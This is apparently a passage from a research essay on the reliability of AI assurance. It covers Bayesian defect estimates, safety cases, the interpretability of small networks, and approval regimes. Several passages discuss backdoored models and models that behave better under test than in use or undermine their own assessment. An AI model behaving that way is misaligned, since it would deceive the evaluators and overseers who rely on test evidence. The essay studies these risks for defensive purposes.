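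The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests were 300 prompts with ten near-identical versions of each, they might count as only about 300. The chance that the model has a defect that shows in one test in 1,000 would then fall only to 1.7%, not to 0.12%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies this problem in conventional software. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

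### Where the starting probability comes from

The clean inspection would lower a starting defect probability of 1% to 0.2%, and one of 50% to 17%. An evaluator of models in a public repository might base the starting probability on how many defective models earlier audits found there. For a new kind of defect in a leading AI model, there may be no such record, in which case the evaluator would have to rely on expert judgement.

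*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a reason to distrust such judgements. People tend to estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters do, but experts in critical software see comparatively few products and seldom learn a reliable product's true failure rate.

The evaluator also has to assume a value for q, the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) call this testability in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that evaluators usually can't demonstrate a lower limit on it, because it is hard to show by experiment that a very rare event is impossible.

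### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference removes the need to guess q. The evaluator states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the worst answer. (A prior distribution says how likely each possible failure rate is before testing.)

In the simplest case, the evaluator states only a probability P that the system is free of the faults in question. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, q. After n clean tests, the probability of handling the next m requests without a failure is then

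[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The evaluator uses the value of q that makes this lowest. If q is high, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if q is very low, the fault is unlikely to cause a failure in the next m requests. So the worst value is in between and depends on m.

In the worked example, P is 97.7% after the clean inspection. The table shows how the risk depends on q after 3,000 clean tests.

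| How often the defect would cause a failure | Chance that the model has the defect | Chance of a failure in the next 3,000 requests | Chance of a failure in the next million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request in 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| One in 4,300 | 1.15% | 0.58% | 1.15% |
| One in 172,000 | 2.25% | 0.04% | 2.24% |
| One in a million | 2.28% | 0.007% | 1.44% |

For the next 3,000 requests, the worst rate is about one in 4,300, so the evaluator can claim at least a 99.4% chance of no failures from this defect. For the next million, the worst rate is about one in 172,000, and the guaranteed chance falls to 97.8%. Over longer periods, this guarantee approaches 97.7%, the probability the evaluator had after the inspection alone. Without the inspection, it would approach 90%.

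This method also deals with the crude and subtle defects, because it allows the defects that the inspection missed to have any failure rate. They can therefore be much harder to find by testing than the ones it caught. The evaluator still has to justify the starting probability and the catch rate, and the method doesn't protect against a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

A prior that looks pessimistic can produce a much less cautious estimate. An evaluator who knows nothing about q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so expect a defective model to fail half the time. Such a model would almost never pass 3,000 tests, so the clean run seems to rule out nearly every defect. In the example, the estimated chance of a failure in the next 3,000 requests would be about 0.0004%, roughly 1/1,500 of the conservative figure.

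An evaluator who assumes less about the failure rate can need many more clean tests. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many would support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 requests correctly. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the evaluator needs 4,602. In one of their conservative versions, the evaluator keeps only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate, and needs 46,861.

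A single failure in testing would invalidate the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. If the evaluator has stated only P, the worst case is then a system that fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers who see a supposedly faultless product fail normally withdraw it and investigate. To recover a useful estimate, the evaluator would need to defend another belief, for example that even a faulty system is unlikely to fail often.

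Being fault-free is a demanding standard. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) apply it to software simple enough that it might never fail in a particular environment. No large language model is that simple, but one could still be free of one class of faults, such as backdoors that leak passwords. Strigini and Povyakalo also outline a version in which a good system has a very low failure rate rather than a failure rate of zero. If models without the defect fail once in a million requests for other reasons, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 3,000 requests rises from 0.58% to about 0.88%.

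### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI assurance

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses conservative Bayesian inference to explain how engineers can justify very high confidence in conventional systems. They argue that testing alone cannot justify it. If a system runs for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take impractically long to demonstrate the failure rates required of commercial aircraft, as Butler and Finelli also calculated.

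Engineers therefore also examine how the system works and how its builders designed it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if this examination gives 95% confidence that there are no faults, n hours of clean tests make another 10n hours without failure likely. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, the worst-case chance of getting through those 10n hours is about 96%. Even without tests, 95% confidence that there are no faults would give at least a 95% chance of getting through any period. An evaluator who wanted 99% confidence of no failure could claim only about 0.7n further hours.

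Confidence can also build in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new system might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start. Each year of clean operation then supports a claim about the next. They accept the criticism that early users face more risk, but consider the method ethically sound if the risk is tolerable from the start. Bootstrapping requires future conditions to resemble past ones, so a developer that replaces its model would have to justify its confidence again.

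Bloomfield and Rushby don't think this approach currently works for AI components. The prior confidence has to come from a near-complete understanding of the design, which they consider infeasible for systems whose behaviour comes from training. They recommend relying on such components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler systems that engineers can verify. A clean inspection of the internals could supply some of the missing confidence, but in the worked example it gives 97.7% confidence for only one kind of defect, and only if the catch rate and starting probability are right.

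### Safety cases with evidence from the internals

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. No published safety case from 2025 or 2026 appears to quantify how much inspecting a model's internals reduces the chance of a defect.

Anthropic has come closest to the structure of the worked example. In 2025 it published a pilot report that it described as roughly a safety case for risks from misaligned models, and said it knew of no complete example from another leading developer. Its later report on Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same steps. According to a review by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), Anthropic first claims that a model from its standard training is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It then reports that its assessment, which included studying the model's internals, found no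 evidence of such goals.

The Anthropic report also covers exercises with deliberately flawed models, which could help estimate a catch rate, and discusses whether the model could have undermined the assessment. The report's starting probability is based partly on experience with earlier models. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that such experience is ambiguous, because a long record without visible problems doesn't prove that earlier products had no faults.

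Reviewers have also found it hard to put numbers on behavioural evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had difficulty quantifying confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks, although the attempt gave them ideas for improving the argument.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. For each claim, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The 4.75 by which the inspection divides the odds is the same kind of ratio. The reviewers did not publish their ratios, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead,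 they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

Companies that build products on these models have even less information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model to use in their own safety arguments. A customer who wanted to do the worked example's calculation would have to find both the starting probability and the catch rate elsewhere.

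## Partial knowledge compared with complete understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby would want a near-complete understanding of an AI component before relying on it heavily. An evaluator with that understanding could predict the network's output on any input, using a description far shorter than a list of all its outputs. The evaluator could also find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, and work out whether two rare signals are independent instead of assuming that they are. Researchers have come close to this level of understanding only in very small networks.

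### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do this with the numbers 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

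The researchers found that it uses trigonometry:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. It does this on five circles. On one of them, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round, and on the others 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113.
2. On each circle, it combines the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
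3. It scores every possible answer by how close it lies to that position, and adds up the scores from the five circles.

If all five circles count equally, the score of an answer c to the sum a + b is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. A single circle would barely separate it from the wrong answers, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. When the cosines from all five circles are added, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

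When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the others improved it slightly. The formula, with a fitted strength for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error on test pairs, so the unexplained 5% slightly increased the error on average, but this doesn't explain what that 5% was.

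Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. But the second step involves multiplication, and much of the computation happens in an MLP layer made of ReLUs, which cannot multiply directly. They showed that the layer's outputs were close to the right values but did not explain how the ReLUs produced them.

### How the ReLUs do it

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained the MLP layer in a related network that adds two numbers from 0 to 58. The network's attention weights are fixed, so it can only average the positions of the two numbers before the MLP layer. Other researchers had already discovered that such networks work by averaging, but had checked the MLP layer by trying every input.

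The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them. If the numbers are at 40° and 100°, their average points to 70°. Their sum is at 140°, so the layer has to double the angle.

Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, φ. If the average points in direction θ, the neuron's output is proportional to ReLU(cos(θ − φ)). The neuron then supports answers near the angle 2φ, twice its own direction. If there were a neuron for every direction, their total support for an answer at angle ψ would be

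∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ − ψ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ − ψ)

where the integral runs once around the circle. This is largest when ψ = 2θ, so the right answer wins.

A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral (the area under a curve) by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. For example, when θ and ψ are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785, and 16 would give 0.693. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons shared among four circles. The neurons are not perfectly spaced, and the average error is between 3% and 5%, depending on the circle.

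The researchers then used their explanation to calculate an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the layer on every input. The limits were between 48% and 70%. A limit below 100% means the explanation has some value, but these limits are more than ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say the limits are loose because their understanding of the approximation is incomplete. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but the researchers could not find a quick way to account for the cancellation. The compact proofs for Max-of-K were loose for a similar reason.

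A smaller part of the network also mattered. Averaging works badly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, because their average is close to the centre and has almost no direction. A formula with this weakness accounted for 86% of the variation in the network's scores. The formula from Nanda and colleagues, which doesn't have the weakness, accounted for 98%, even though this network works by averaging.

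Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second signal at twice the main frequency, which appears in most neurons. This signal helps the right answer most where averaging is least reliable. An evaluator who dismissed it as noise would have expected the network to perform poorly on inputs it handles well. In another network, a small unexplained part could just as easily cause failures that the main explanation doesn't predict.

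The explanation also doesn't fit every network trained on the task. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how training produces single-frequency neurons in two-layer networks, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on the task does not always give it a single frequency. Evaluators therefore have to check each new network, even if they understand others trained on the same task.

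### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Modular addition has a neat mathematical structure that researchers could recognise in the weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of much smaller networks (8 to 1,408 weights), most of which nobody at ARC has fully explained. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update the same few neurons after each one.

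For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. To pass the practical test, the estimate must match random sampling. The stricter test, for full understanding, uses surprise accounting and requires the total surprise to be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. That number roughly measures how unlikely it would be to find such a good network by choosing weights at random.

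| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How far ARC has explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly, with no adequate estimate of its accuracy |

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The network with 10 weights in effect calculates

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

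and picks x₁ if D is positive or x₀ if it is negative. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, D always has the right sign. The other two contain the pairs that are nearly equal, and there the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal too. They match to about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only on a thin sliver of pairs. That sliver contains about 1/(2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000, of all pairs, which is very close to the measured error rate.

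This estimate took a few calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 for the close match in the other two. ARC considers it plausible that training used about that much optimisation, because it probably had to make the coefficients match.

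Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them do. Several of them track the largest number so far with a recent number left out. In the list 3, 9, 5, for example, the maximum is 9 if the 3 or the 5 is left out, but 5 if the 9 is left out. Comparing these maxima gives the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one.

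But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match them to most of the neurons in the trained network. ARC therefore knows a good way to do the task, but not how the trained network does it or why that network is wrong on 4.7% of lists. Running the trained network on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points and take only about 30 million multiplications. ARC says that matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate for this network would be a major research breakthrough.

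The smaller network is difficult because training created structure in it that nobody at ARC has fully identified. Size is not the main obstacle, since the network that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 200,000 weights, and ARC's cumulant propagation beats sampling on random networks of about that size.

### What researchers can explain in large models

Researchers have no generally accepted figure for how much of a large language model's computation they can explain, partly because they have not agreed on how to measure it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, and proposes a common framework for judging explanations of those mechanisms.

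A single percentage for how much of a model is understood could also be misleading. It would be higher if it measured how well researchers can describe the model's activations than if it measured how well they can explain how the model computes them. Sparse autoencoders can extract many recognisable features from a large model's activations, but Yip and colleagues describe finding compact explanations of the nonlinear steps between activations as an open problem. In the modular-addition network, researchers had good descriptions of what entered and left the MLP layer before anyone could explain what happened inside it.

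Knowing what a model represents also doesn't reveal what it will do. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam et al., 2026) cites a study of a model in one clinical setting that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazard information in the model's internals and how well its outputs reflected that information.

### The dispute over how much understanding is needed

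Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand completely how a model works, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims to develop methods that help with particular safety tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has taken the pragmatic approach since 2025. The company needed only partial knowledge of Gemini's internals to build its probes for detecting cyberattacks.

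The main argument for seeking complete understanding is that dangerous behaviour could come from whatever researchers leave unexplained. Yip and colleagues argue that an explanation with gaps at the nonlinear steps may be useless for detecting anomalies or guaranteeing worst-case behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

ARC shares the ambition of full understanding but thinks its supporters have spent too much effort on partly understanding extremely complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. The small networks in AlgZoo perform tasks that language models can easily do, so ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model. This is a persuasive warning about how far away full understanding is, but it doesn't count against pragmatic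 work, which can succeed without a full explanation.

The problem for pragmatic researchers is instead that simpler methods may work just as well. Konrad and colleagues cite a comparison in which prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than sparse autoencoders did.

ARC wants explanations for an algorithm to use rather than for people to read, so it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". The drawback is that people could not judge the explanations by reading them, and would have to rely on tests of the algorithm and arguments about why it works. ARC also expects that partial success could be useful in practice, for example in estimating rare failures.

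Outside these camps, expert opinion is cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July 2026 report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that methods for putting numerical bounds on behaviour could one day offer assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It also concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about leading AI systems. The report says it is unclear how much practical value new mechanistic interpretability techniques add to simpler ones. It acknowledges that some developers already use the new techniques to supplement alignment tests and monitor models in use, but says the main goal of safety research in this area should be to find out whether they offer practical advantages.

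### Approving a model that nobody fully understands

Konrad and colleagues think regulators and companies should stop making a model's deployment depend on an explanation of its internals, a mistake they call the "open-box fallacy". They compare AI to surgery, where hospitals don't need a theory of how a surgeon's brain works because they rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

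They propose to approve each use of a model separately, and only if it meets six conditions:

- The approval covers a defined set of tasks.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors the model for failures after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected by its decisions can appeal.
- There is a plan for withdrawing approval.

A model that failed any one of these would not get approval, however well it did on the others. The focus on particular uses makes sense because a model's abilities can vary greatly between similar tasks. In one experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution.

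The comparison with surgeons works best when failures are visible and no single one is catastrophic, because monitoring can then catch a problem early. It works less well for a hidden backdoor, which might cause no failures until someone uses it. Konrad and colleagues recognise that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and recommend using several kinds of evaluator. But if all the evaluators examine only the outputs, the same deception could mislead them all. Konrad and colleagues accept evidence from the internals as one input to the decision, and it could be especially valuable here. Their six conditions also describe whether safeguards exist, not how often the model fails.

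*Frontier AI Auditing* instead grades how much confidence an audit deserves, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels they rely on this less, examine more of the company and get deeper access to confidential information, which can include the model's internals. The paper recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for leading AI systems, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

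At the top level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. That would be a major improvement on current audits, but it would not rule out deception by the model, because even with full access, an auditor might be unable to tell what the weights do.

### What a complete explanation would leave open

A complete explanation of how a network works still leaves open what the network should do. If a shop used the network from Nanda and colleagues, which adds modulo 113, as a calculator, it would add $100 and $50 and get $37. The trigonometric account of the network predicts this answer, which is a mistake only because the shop needs ordinary addition. Critics of guaranteed safe AI raise the same objection to proofs, and specifying what counts as a mistake is much harder for a language model.

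An explanation of the network also doesn't show which inputs it will receive. ARC's estimate of one error in 13,000 for its smallest network assumes that the two numbers are independent and come from a standard normal distribution. If they always differed by less than one part in 2,048, the same network would get about half of the pairs wrong. An evaluator who understood the network could quickly calculate either error rate, but would first need to know which pairs to expect. For a language model, the inputs depend on its users, anyone trying to attack it and how people's habits change after its release. A complete explanation would at least show the evaluator which inputs to watch for, such as pairs of nearly equal numbers.
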